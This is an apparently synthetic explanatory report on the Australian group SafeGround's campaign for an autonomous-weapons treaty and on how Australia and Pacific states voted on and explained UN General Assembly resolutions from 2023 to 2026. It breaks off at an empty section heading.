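# SafeGround and Australia's votes on the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons

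## SafeGround, the First Committee and the resolutions since 2023

An autonomous weapons system selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without a person choosing each target. Diplomats at the United Nations call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners call them "killer robots". The loitering munition, which circles over an area while its sensors search for something to attack, already partly fits this description. Both sides in Ukraine reportedly use versions with autonomous functions, according to SafeGround's short briefing booklet *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

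From 2023 to 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution a year on autonomous weapons, each by a very large majority, and states voted on another in autumn 2026. None of the first three opened treaty negotiations. SafeGround wants the Australian government to go beyond voting for such resolutions and back a treaty.

SafeGround is an Australian not-for-profit that works to reduce the harm done by old munitions and new weapons technology. It coordinates the Australian campaign of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition founded in 2012, with more than 240 member organisations in about 70 countries. The other Australian members are Digital Rights Watch, the Independent and Peaceful Australia Network, the Medical Association for the Prevention of War, Pax Christi Australia and two regional Quaker bodies.

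The coalition's central demand is a treaty, which diplomats call a "legally binding instrument". States that joined would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control, for instance because the operator cannot limit where and for how long the weapon runs, or cannot predict what will trigger it. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, subject to rules that keep people in control of them. SafeGround defines meaningful control as the control needed to reduce the operational and ethical dangers and to let existing law work. That law is chiefly international humanitarian law, under which armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, keep civilian harm in proportion and take precautions before attacking. According to SafeGround, Australia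 insists that no new law is necessary.

### How a resolution comes about

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members belong to it, and each has one vote. The 2025 draft resolution on autonomous weapons, L.41, followed the committee's usual procedure.

Austria and twenty other states sponsored the UN General Assembly draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), numbered L.41 and dated 14 October. Vanuatu had joined them by the time Austria introduced the draft in the committee on the group's behalf. States can sign on as sponsors until the vote. On 4 November, for example, the committee's secretary asked whether any delegation missing from the on-screen list wished to sponsor a different draft, and added Congo, according to the automatic record at UN Transcripts. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution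 on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 31 sponsors for L.41 by the time of its vote.

The voting phase opened on 30 October with general statements and explanations of vote, in which states briefly give their reasons and reservations (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). States may also explain their votes afterwards. Egypt did so in 2023 after voting in favour, when its representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN press release reprinted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Seventeen states, including Australia, explained their votes that year. Some states give joint explanations, and the United Kingdom spoke for a group in 2025.

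Before the committee votes on a whole draft, any state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph. A government can then oppose one phrase and still support the rest, and the sponsors can see which paragraphs have less support. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on L.41, and the committee voted on eleven of its seventeen paragraphs. Two of them drew the fewest votes in favour, 135 each, while the whole draft received 156. In one, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating a treaty, and in the other it called for work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations". Much of the gap arose because only about 150 states took part in each paragraph vote, compared with 169 in the vote on the whole draft. But 14 states abstained on the first of these paragraphs and 13 on the second, compared with 8 on the whole draft, so some of the reluctance was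 about treaty negotiations.

The committee then sends the UN General Assembly a report recommending the drafts for adoption. The full Assembly votes on them again, including on contested paragraphs, and each text that passes receives a resolution number. L.41 became resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025. The UN secretariat publishes each state's committee votes in documents such as the General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), so campaigners can check how their government voted.

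In 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, and delegations asked for 160 votes on proposals or parts of them, according to a United Nations press release. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee, calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" that is no longer a place for political debate.

The resolution does not bind states, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament. In L.41 the Assembly "encourages" states to hold further exchanges, "stresses" an urgent need, and "calls upon" governments to finish some work. It "decides" only to put the subject on its own agenda for the next year, in the last paragraph. A resolution can start work within the UN, such as a report or a meeting, but a government that votes yes takes on no duty to join a treaty or change a weapons programme.

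### The other forum

Most of the detailed work happens in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as incendiary weapons. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and have given the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. In the General Assembly, which decides by vote, five states cannot block a resolution that 164 support.

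The consensus rule is also in the Group's instructions. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Elements" are the components of a possible agreement, and "without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether that agreement would be a treaty or something weaker.

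SafeGround thinks the arrangement has failed. The Group had a mandate to recommend a policy option by 2021 but did not, and in SafeGround's view "a small handful of states" abuse the rule to obstruct agreement. Austria's ambassador made a different complaint, telling a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum that many countries, particularly in that region, have not joined the CCW, although the weapons would affect everybody (Kmentt, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*). He said this was why Austria and its partners went to the General Assembly in 2023.

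Consensus still has an advantage, because a text adopted in Geneva has the consent of every party present, including any that build these weapons. A majority in New York can outvote such states without changing what they do. The sponsors seem to have recognised this, because they wrote each resolution to support the Geneva talks rather than replace them.

### What each resolution asked for

**Resolution 78/241 (2023).** The resolution built on a joint statement by 70 states in 2022. The Secretary-General wanted a treaty by 2026, and in October 2023 he and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law. The draft resolution, L.56, was more modest. The Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the problem, asked the Secretary-General for a report on the views of states that could also include those of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists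 and industry, and put autonomous weapons on its agenda for the following year. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the vote as a step forward but regretted that the text did not call for negotiations.

The Secretary-General's report came out in July 2024. It sorted the submissions into definitions, concerns and possible benefits, discussions so far, and next steps, and added his own conclusions, according to the summary in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a simulated UN session.

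**Resolution 79/62 (2024).** The Assembly adopted this resolution, drafted as L.77, to arrange two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 on that report. The consultations were open to all UN members, which the CCW talks are not, and delegates could take up matters such as ethics and human rights that get less attention in Geneva. They were to proceed "in full complementarity" with the Group of Governmental Experts. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) complained that a small number of "highly-militarised states" had forced the sponsors to narrow the text. SafeGround counts Australia among those states. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025.

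**Resolution 80/57 (2025).** In the main paragraph of L.41, the Assembly turned back to Geneva and called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". That is closer to the coalition's demand than a report or a two-day meeting, but the instrument need not be a treaty, and the Assembly set no date. It encouraged "further exchanges" but arranged no more consultations, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots. The wording on the Secretary-General also softened. In 2024 the Assembly noted his calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty. A year later it noted his calls to "commence" them, and his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction.

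The number of sponsors also changed, from 43 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Denmark sponsored the first text but neither of the next two. Australia sponsored none of the three. The UN library's catalogue record for resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists Russia and China under "additional sponsors", but this is probably a filing error. Those names come from the minutes of the 51st plenary meeting, and the General Assembly voted on the resolution at the 52nd.

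### The totals

The 2023 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from the editions of the same list for those years. A dash means the figure is unknown.

| Year and text | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, L.56 | Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | 177 |
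| 2023, 78/241 | Plenary | 152 | 4 | 11 | 167 |
| 2024, L.77 | Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | 177 |
| 2024, 79/62 | Plenary | 166 | 3 | 15 | 184 |
| 2025, L.41 | Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | 169 |
| 2025, 80/57 | Plenary | 164 | 6 | 7 | 177 |
| 2026 | Committee | 163 | – | – | – |

In 2023 the resolution received twelve fewer votes in favour in the plenary than in the committee, mostly because ten fewer states voted (see the last column). Delegations, especially small ones, sometimes miss votes, and an absent state counts neither for nor against. The three extra abstentions may mean that a few governments became slightly less supportive.

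In 2024, unlike in 2023, the resolution gained yes votes between the First Committee and the plenary. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the five extra votes to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The post also compares the 166 yes votes with the 152 of the year before, but seventeen more states took part in the 2024 plenary than in that of 2023. As a share of the states voting, the yes votes stayed between 90 and 93 per cent in all six votes from 2023 to 2025.

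### The 2026 vote

In early September 2026, 128 countries at the Geneva talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. In Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the news agency AFP described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In an August briefing, the Stop Killer Robots coalition (2026) had urged states to use the First Committee to declare their intention to start negotiations urgently, and then to agree on a mandate for a new protocol to the CCW at its November review conference. If consensus failed there, the coalition wanted states to take another procedural route.

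The committee voted before the conference, with 163 states in favour, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than the committee's total in 2025, but it does not show that support had grown, because the number of states voting has not been established. The wording of the 2026 resolution, the votes against, the abstentions and any plenary result also remain to be established. In the three earlier years the plenary voted in December. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended with a promise of more talks but no firm commitment, after opposition from Russia.

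## How Australia voted and explained its votes

UN records confirm two of Australia's votes on whole texts, both in favour, in the First Committee in 2023 and in the plenary in 2024. Australia explained its 2023 vote in its own name, and in 2025 it joined an explanation that the United Kingdom read out for fifteen states. In both statements it favoured keeping discussion of the subject in Geneva, and in 2023 it added that it was too early to negotiate a treaty.

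In the table, "unconfirmed" means only that the facts are not established. It does not mean that Australia abstained, stayed away or kept silent.

| Year | Committee vote | Plenary vote | Explanation of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes, and yes on all eleven separate paragraphs | Unconfirmed | Its own, 1 November |
| 2024 | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Joint, read by the United Kingdom, 4 November |
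| 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Votes on the whole texts

The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the official record of the 2023 committee vote, lists Australia among the 164 states in favour. The plenary voted seven weeks later, on 22 December. Australia had little reason to change its position in that time, but its plenary vote is unconfirmed.

The position was reversed in 2024. In the UN General Assembly's roll call on 2 December, Australia voted for resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York. Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states, whose views were similar to Australia's, had all voted for the 2023 draft in committee but abstained in the 2024 plenary, so Australia could have abstained without standing out.

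Australia probably voted yes in committee that year too. Only 16 of the 177 states that took part voted no or abstained, according to totals from Stop Killer Robots, and Australia supported the text in the plenary four weeks later.

The 2025 committee vote is harder to reconstruct. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), gives totals but doesn't name the states. Delegations' statements fill in some of the names. Israel voted no, Russia and the United States said they opposed the draft, China abstained and Iran had announced that it would abstain. That leaves two no votes and six abstentions unidentified. It would be surprising if Australia had cast one of them, because it had just joined a joint statement that was broadly favourable to the text. But joining the statement is weak evidence of a yes vote, because six of the fifteen states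 that joined it had abstained in the 2024 plenary.

Australia sponsored none of the first three texts. In 2023 South Korea's representative thanked "Australia and the other sponsors" for preparing the draft, but this is almost certainly a slip for Austria, which submitted it. Other countries in the region did sponsor the 2025 UN General Assembly draft, which lists New Zealand, Kiribati and Tonga among its original sponsors. It is unconfirmed whether Australia sponsored the 2026 text.

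### Votes on single paragraphs

A UN resolution opens with preambular paragraphs, which give the background, and continues with numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly asks for or decides something. In a paragraph vote, a yes means that the state wants to keep the paragraph. These are the paragraphs that drew most of the opposition in 2023, and the three in 2025 that bear most directly on what should happen next:

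| Paragraph | What it did | For–against–abstaining | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, preambular 6 | Referred to human rights | 148–5–8 | Yes |
| 2023, preambular 7 | Acknowledged conferences on the subject, including regional ones | 147–4–11 | Yes |
| 2023, operative 3 | Sought the views of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry | 152–3–9 | Yes |
| 2023, operative 4 | Put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024 | 154–3–9 | Yes |
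| 2025, preambular 10 | Noted the Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating a treaty | 135–3–14 | Unconfirmed |
| 2025, operative 3 | Called for work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations" | 135–5–13 | Unconfirmed |
| 2025, operative 4 | Put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 | 140–4–8 | Unconfirmed |

Russia voted against all four 2023 paragraphs in the table. Its representative complained of too much focus on human rights and of an attempt to move the discussion from Geneva to the UN. Iran, which abstained, thought human rights did not belong in the text and objected to praise for a conference that had excluded some states.

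Australia supported these paragraphs and the seven others put to a vote, and the United States also supported all eleven. Among Australia's other partners, Poland abstained on three preambular paragraphs. South Africa abstained on the request for the Secretary-General's report, because of the cost and because the CCW's parties had already given their views in Geneva. Australia valued the Geneva talks just as much, but it voted for the report and stated its reservations in its explanation of vote.

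However, these votes are weak evidence of whether Australia supports a treaty. None of the paragraphs called for negotiations, so Australia could support them all without changing its position on the campaign's central demand.

Two of the 2025 paragraphs, preambular 10 and operative 3, came closer to it. Australia's votes on them would be more informative than any of its 2023 votes, especially if it abstained. A yes vote would be weaker evidence, because "noting" the Secretary-General's calls does not mean endorsing them, and operative paragraph 3 does not mention a treaty.

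### Australia's explanation in 2023

Australia's representative, Ms. Carr, spoke after the vote on 1 November. She said the text "could have benefited from certain modifications" but did not say which.

She welcomed the Secretary-General's report because it could give the Group of Governmental Experts "additional impetus" by drawing on a broader range of views. She said the report should be balanced, include the views of all UN members, and take a pragmatic approach to progress that could win consensus in the CCW. She also welcomed the chance for civil society to contribute. Australia therefore supported the report mainly as a way to help the talks in Geneva, and gave no sign of wanting it to lead to talks elsewhere.

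Australia still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum because it brings together states with diverse security interests and draws on a wide range of experts. Ms. Carr called the proposals already made there an excellent basis for further work, and said that Australia had engaged with all of them, including those for a treaty. Its preferred proposal was a set of draft articles it had submitted in March 2023 with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The articles set out how existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

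Australia had two main reservations. It did not support "parallel processes that would be detrimental" to the work in the CCW, and it thought the time was "not yet right" to negotiate a treaty because states first had to clarify how existing law applies. Australia's representative ended by saying she hoped the CCW's parties would agree on a strong mandate for 2024 at their meeting later that month.

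Australia was arguing about the order of work, a much milder position than Russia's. Russia told the committee that existing law needed no updating and that it opposed any treaty on these weapons, while Australia left a treaty open as a later step. The order Australia proposed makes some sense, because governments that disagree about what the law already forbids will also disagree about what a treaty should add.

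Other states that voted yes did not accept that order. Argentina also praised the CCW, but reminded the committee that it and other countries had proposed a new protocol there, with both prohibitions and regulations. A government can therefore prefer to negotiate in Geneva and still want a treaty now. Egypt's representative argued that even if an algorithm could work out what is lawful, it could never determine what is ethical. If that is right, clarifying the existing law will not settle whether new prohibitions are needed.

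Australia also did not say how to decide when the clarification would be complete. In a forum that works by consensus, a single state could delay its completion for years, so waiting for it could have much the same effect as refusing, whatever Australia intended.

### The American explanation on the same day

Australia's statement closely resembled one the United States had made earlier in the meeting, before the vote. The American representative, Ms. Storsve, also supported the text while saying it could be improved. She too wanted a balanced report that would help the Group of Governmental Experts, welcomed civil society's views, called the draft articles the best vehicle for progress and hoped for a strong mandate for 2024. She also took the same position in substance on a treaty, saying that the time was not right and that states had to clarify existing law before they could negotiate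 one responsibly.

Ms. Carr acknowledged the overlap in part, prefacing her description of the kind of report Australia wanted with "As others before me have said". The two governments had submitted the same draft articles, so some resemblance is natural and does not show that one wrote the other's words.

Where the statements differ, Australia's is slightly softer. The United States called the CCW "uniquely appropriate", while Australia called it the most appropriate forum. The United States rejected outright a parallel process or any other effort to undermine the central role of the Group of Governmental Experts. Australia rejected parallel processes "that would be detrimental". Australia may have meant that all parallel processes do harm, but its wording can also be read as leaving room for talks outside Geneva that support the work there. Its 2024 vote for consultations in New York fits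 that second reading, because they were meant to complement the Geneva talks. The United States also voted for the consultations, so the two countries' different wording did not yet lead them to vote differently.

### The joint explanation of 2025

By the following year the two governments' positions had diverged. On 4 November 2025 the British representative explained the position of fifteen states on L.41. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), they were Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The group included all seven countries behind the draft articles except the United States.

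The group thanked Austria and the other sponsors for their constructive engagement. It supported the draft's recognition that multilateral discussion should continue, and its call on the Group of Governmental Experts to finish its work. It also said that any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome". In practice, the latter requirement means that states should not commit to a treaty before they start negotiating.

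The second condition responds to an omission in the draft. In operative paragraph 3 the Assembly mentioned the elements of an instrument that the experts were developing, but left out two parts of their mandate: that they should not prejudge the instrument's nature, and that they should also consider "other possible measures". The British representative quoted the mandate with both parts restored. Russia had also noticed the omission, and accused the sponsors of using only the parts of the mandate that suited them. It gave this as a reason to vote against the draft, whereas the fifteen states recorded their own reading and stated no opposition to the text.

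The group also responded to the complaint that many countries are outside the CCW by inviting them to join or, if they were not ready, to attend the experts' meetings as observers. Observers can speak in those meetings but do not have the same standing as parties when the parties make decisions.

The joint statement is a little more open to negotiations than Australia's 2023 statement. The group did not say that the time was not yet right for a treaty or that clarifying existing law had to come first, and it did not mention the draft articles. It called for a consensus outcome in 2026 and looked forward to agreeing on next steps at that year's review conference. This does not establish that Australia had changed its mind, because fifteen governments had to agree on every sentence and the joint text may leave out views that some of them still hold.

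The United States explained its opposition at the same meeting. Its representative said that operative paragraph 3 did not reflect what states had agreed in the CCW, that the New York consultations "were not helpful", and that the Assembly should not take up the subject again in 2026 while the Geneva process was under way. The joint statement contained none of these objections. Australia had delivered a statement for 21 countries at the consultations, according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

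The American representative spoke as if the vote had already taken place, but the committee had put it off until 6 November. After the vote that day, only China, Israel and India explained their positions on L.41, and Australia gave no explanation of its own.

In 2025 Australia also made a statement on a separate resolution, about AI in the command of nuclear weapons. That statement is easy to confuse with an explanation of this vote. According to a United Nations press release, 44 states abstained on the separate resolution in the plenary. Its draft was numbered L.56, the same as the 2023 draft on autonomous weapons, because the committee restarts its numbering each year.

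## What SafeGround did to influence the votes

SafeGround lobbied the Australian government mostly in public, through articles, briefing material and appeals to supporters to write to their members of parliament. It approached Pacific governments directly, and has published much more about that work.

### Lobbying in Australia

The public record of the Australian lobbying is sparse and includes no letter, petition, ministerial meeting or parliamentary submission in which SafeGround asked Australia to vote a particular way on the resolutions. The group may have lobbied officials privately, but the posts it lists under its Australian work are reports, commentary and a short primer.

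In *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023), the international coalition Stop Killer Robots asked every government to vote yes. It also published a list of five reasons and a set of frequently asked questions. It is unclear whether SafeGround made this request to the Australian government. Campaigning in Britain is better documented. According to UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, human rights groups asked the British foreign secretary to co-sponsor the resolution and vote for it, and the government replied.

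SafeGround's own policy demands were that Australia join the states calling for new international law and write a clearer domestic policy. Matilda Byrne, who coordinates the Australian campaign from SafeGround, set them out in July 2023, a few months before the first vote, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*. The government's position at the time was that it "remains to be convinced". Byrne also reported that the government would not confirm that humans would keep control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets. The Department of Defence said only that the chain of command remained accountable.

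A few members of parliament had already taken up the subject. *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (McNabb 2021), written for SafeGround, reported that Josh Wilson questioned the Department of Defence in August 2021 and that it called a ban or a new legal framework "premature". That November Maria Vamvakinou told parliament that Australia should support binding rules. SafeGround publicised both interventions, but whether it prompted them is unknown. Both members belonged to the Labor Party, then in opposition. Labor has governed since May 2022 without accepting the case for a treaty, so having sympathisers in the party has not been enough to secure its support for one.

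Other groups also appealed to the government. Amnesty International's *Amnesty Calls on Australia to Support a Ban on Killer Robots* describes a letter to Marise Payne, who was foreign minister until 2022, so the letter predates the resolutions. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) asked Australia to commit at the coming General Assembly session to working urgently towards a treaty. Australia voted for that year's resolution, but there is no sign that it made the commitment.

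On 2 December 2024, the day of that plenary vote, *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots* (Byrne, 2024) asked supporters to write to their local MPs to encourage "some political scrutiny", but did not mention the resolution. In its 2025 booklet, SafeGround also invited parliamentarians to sign the coalition's pledge to support their governments in negotiating new international law.

Parliamentary inquiries gave campaigners a chance to argue their case. In November 2024 a parliamentary defence subcommittee published *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, which cited no evidence from SafeGround. The Australian Human Rights Commission made a similar argument to SafeGround's, that Australia should prohibit lethal weapons designed to work without human oversight. But the subcommittee accepted that existing law was adequate, in particular the duty to review the legality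 of new weapons before using them.

The next defence inquiry also covered autonomous systems. The Parliament of Australia's *List of submissions* shows that weapons and drone companies such as Anduril, DroneShield and Shield AI sent submissions in 2025. It does not name SafeGround or any of its Australian coalition partners, but two of the thirty submissions are anonymous, so one of these groups may have taken part.

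In 2026 the campaign turned to AUKUS, the security agreement between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to AUKUS Inquiry* (2026), posted that September, raised the three countries' joint work on autonomous weapons. In Transcend Media Service's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (2026), a reprint of an article for Declassified Australia, Byrne argued that shared legal limits would help the three countries because they interpret existing law differently. She also counted Australia among the 156 states that voted for the 2025 draft in committee. Her statement makes it more likely that Australia voted yes, but it comes from the campaign rather than a UN roll call.

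### From Geneva to New York

SafeGround began contacting Pacific governments in September 2021, two years before the first resolution. It wanted them to join the debate and support a treaty. According to SafeGround's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Pacific*, it started with countries that had diplomatic missions in Geneva and had signed or joined the treaties against landmines or cluster munitions.

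This plan lasted about three months. *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly* (Elisuessen, 2025) explains that Nauru was the only Pacific island state in the CCW and that the region's missions in Geneva dealt mostly with trade. In December 2021 SafeGround spoke to Tim Wright of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), whose Australian branch had worked with Pacific states for years on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. SafeGround learned that these states had much better representation in New York and moved its efforts there.

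These states could take part and vote in New York without joining the CCW. But Jeanne Wills, a member of SafeGround's national committee, said Pacific diplomats rarely attended First Committee sessions because each had to cover several committees.

SafeGround contacted fourteen governments in all, hoping that support from one would have a "snowball" effect on the others. Two of them, the Cook Islands and Niue, are not UN members and could not vote on the resolutions.

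Wills approached the other twelve in October 2024, when she attended the First Committee with the Stop Killer Robots delegation. She offered briefings and written material, and spoke with representatives of Fiji, Kiribati, Palau, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. She found them keen to learn what other Pacific delegations thought. She said that no Pacific representative had ever disputed the need for a new legal instrument, though this does not mean that their governments would commit to supporting one.

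Elisuessen calls this SafeGround's second visit to the General Assembly but does not date the first. The first visit may have been in autumn 2023, when the committee first voted on autonomous weapons, or in 2022, when SafeGround was already focusing on the UN in New York.

It is also unclear whether SafeGround sent anyone in 2025 or 2026. Civil society groups took part in the New York consultations of 12–13 May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), but it is unconfirmed whether SafeGround was among them. As of July 2026, the only post under the General Assembly tag on SafeGround's website was the account of Wills's visit.

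### How the Pacific states voted in 2024

Elisuessen lists how the twelve states voted on the 2024 draft and which of them formally supported treaty negotiations. The article gives 5 November as the date the General Assembly adopted the resolution, but that was the date of the committee vote. The plenary vote followed on 2 December, and the UN roll call for it differs from SafeGround's list for Fiji.

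| State | Discussions with Wills | Committee vote, by SafeGround's account | Plenary vote, by UN roll call | Supports treaty negotiations, by SafeGround's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Kiribati | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palau | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Tonga | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Tuvalu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Vanuatu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
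| Marshall Islands | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Micronesia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nauru | No | "No vote" | Did not vote | Not listed |
| Papua New Guinea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samoa | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solomon Islands | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

SafeGround's statement that Nauru "recorded a no vote" probably means that Nauru did not vote, rather than that it voted against the draft. Three states voted against the draft in committee, and three did so in the plenary, where they were Belarus, North Korea and Russia. If the same three opposed it in committee, Nauru cannot have done so.

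Fiji's vote is harder to explain. Fiji may have voted yes in November and abstained in December, in which case both lists are right. But the yes votes rose from 161 to 166 between the two stages, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum names five states that account for the increase. If Fiji had stopped voting yes, a net gain of five would have required at least six new yes votes. So either the post missed a state or SafeGround was wrong about Fiji's committee vote. An abstention at either stage is odd, because in May Fiji had called for treaty negotiations to begin immediately.

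### The submissions by SafeGround and Fiji

Fiji made that call in a submission that the UN General Assembly published with the Secretary-General's 2024 report. Kiribati sent a submission too. The UN had invited all governments to write, so both states had a reason to do so without prompting from SafeGround. Both submissions predate Wills's visit that October, though not SafeGround's earlier outreach.

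SafeGround's own submission, dated 25 May 2024, repeated the coalition's demand for a treaty with two bans and rules for all other autonomous weapons. Much of it concerned the Pacific. SafeGround warned that armed groups and criminals could use the weapons for drug trafficking, illegal fishing or political unrest, and that many Pacific states have no military or only small peacekeeping forces. It also raised the environmental damage that weapons cause and the energy that AI consumes.

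Fiji's submission contains the same two bans in almost the same words, and the same warnings about criminals, armed groups and the environment. Both texts refer to studies indicating that AI "could substantially contribute to climate change", and both end with thanks for the chance to share "our views and recommendations". Fiji could have taken the bans from other coalition material, but the point about AI's energy use is more distinctive, since Stop Killer Robots left it out of its own submission. Byrne repeated the point in June 2024, in nearly the same words as SafeGround's submission, in Declassified Australia's *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024).

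Fiji and SafeGround probably worked from common material, though this does not establish who wrote it. Fiji also added points of its own. It called the General Assembly the ideal place to negotiate, whereas SafeGround named no forum, and it wanted the treaty to hold armed forces accountable for their carbon emissions.

### Signs of influence

The similarity between the two submissions is the best evidence that SafeGround affected what a government said. It is much weaker evidence of influence on votes, since Fiji later abstained in the plenary.

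The votes provide little evidence of SafeGround's influence, because 86 per cent of all UN members supported the resolution in the 2024 plenary. Ten of the twelve Pacific states, or 83 per cent, voted yes. They included five of the six Pacific states that held discussions with Wills and five of the six that did not. SafeGround had been in touch with the region for three years by then, so it may have influenced all twelve, but the votes are not evidence that it did. The resolution would still have passed by 156 votes to 3 if all ten Pacific supporters had stayed away.

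Countries' support for a treaty does not match Wills's discussions either. Micronesia, Papua New Guinea and Samoa formally supported negotiations but had no discussions with her that October. Palau, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu did have discussions with her but are not on SafeGround's list of supporters.

Sponsorship is more informative, because it takes some initiative and few states do it. Kiribati was one of 27 sponsors in 2024 and also set out its concerns to the Assembly in its own name. Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu sponsored the 2025 resolution, and Wills had held discussions with all three the year before. Successful lobbying could explain this, but governments that are already interested are also more likely to agree to a meeting. Kiribati may have decided to sponsor the 2024 draft before it spoke to Wills.

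The Pacific states had other reasons to take an interest. Austria and its partners were seeking support for the resolutions, and the Philippines hosted a regional conference in Manila. Declassified Australia reports that Palau's vice-president asked there for discussions that took account of small island states' concerns about climate change and environmental damage.

There is no stronger public evidence, such as a statement by a Pacific official crediting SafeGround or correspondence showing that a government changed its plans after hearing from the group. SafeGround calls its move to New York "highly successful", but it is describing closer relationships with Kiribati, Vanuatu and others, not changed votes.

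There is even less evidence that SafeGround influenced Australia's votes. Australia's yes votes in 2023 and 2024 can be explained without lobbying, because the United States voted the same way and in 2023 gave nearly the same reasons. Byrne wrote in 2023 that Australia had become more constructive in Geneva, but she did not credit the campaign. The government has kept its position on a treaty, the issue on which SafeGround most wanted movement. In 2021 the Department of Defence called a new legal framework premature, and in 2026 Australia still opposed a binding instrument, according to Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*.

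## How the campaign judged Australia beside other states

SafeGround judges Australia by its position on a treaty rather than by its votes, and says this position puts it in a minority. The government replies that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any new agreement should be made in the CCW. The clearest test came in September 2025, when 42 states called for negotiations inside the CCW and Australia did not join them.

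### SafeGround's argument

In its 2025 booklet, SafeGround says that most states support a treaty, while Australia insists that new international law is not required. It concludes that Australia is resisting where it should be acting "in step with global progress". McNabb had noted in December 2021 that a majority of countries wanted a treaty.

The booklet covers the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but does not mention Australia's votes on them. Byrne discussed the votes in the February 2026 article reprinted by Transcend Media Service. She acknowledged that Australia had voted for the 2025 draft, but objected that it then failed to support moves towards negotiations in Geneva. She wrote that Australia's claim to support progress "appears empty", and placed all three AUKUS partners among the "small handful of countries" that reject a new treaty.

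Byrne also judged the government against its own statements. In September 2025 the foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Byrne complained that in the General Assembly that autumn, Australia spoke only about the work of the Group of Governmental Experts and not about the dangers of the weapons.

SafeGround's second premise is blunter than Australia's own wording. In 2023 Australia told the First Committee that it was too early for a treaty, which leaves open the possibility that one will be needed later. But Powell reports that Australia opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient, which is very close to SafeGround's description.

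### How many states support a treaty

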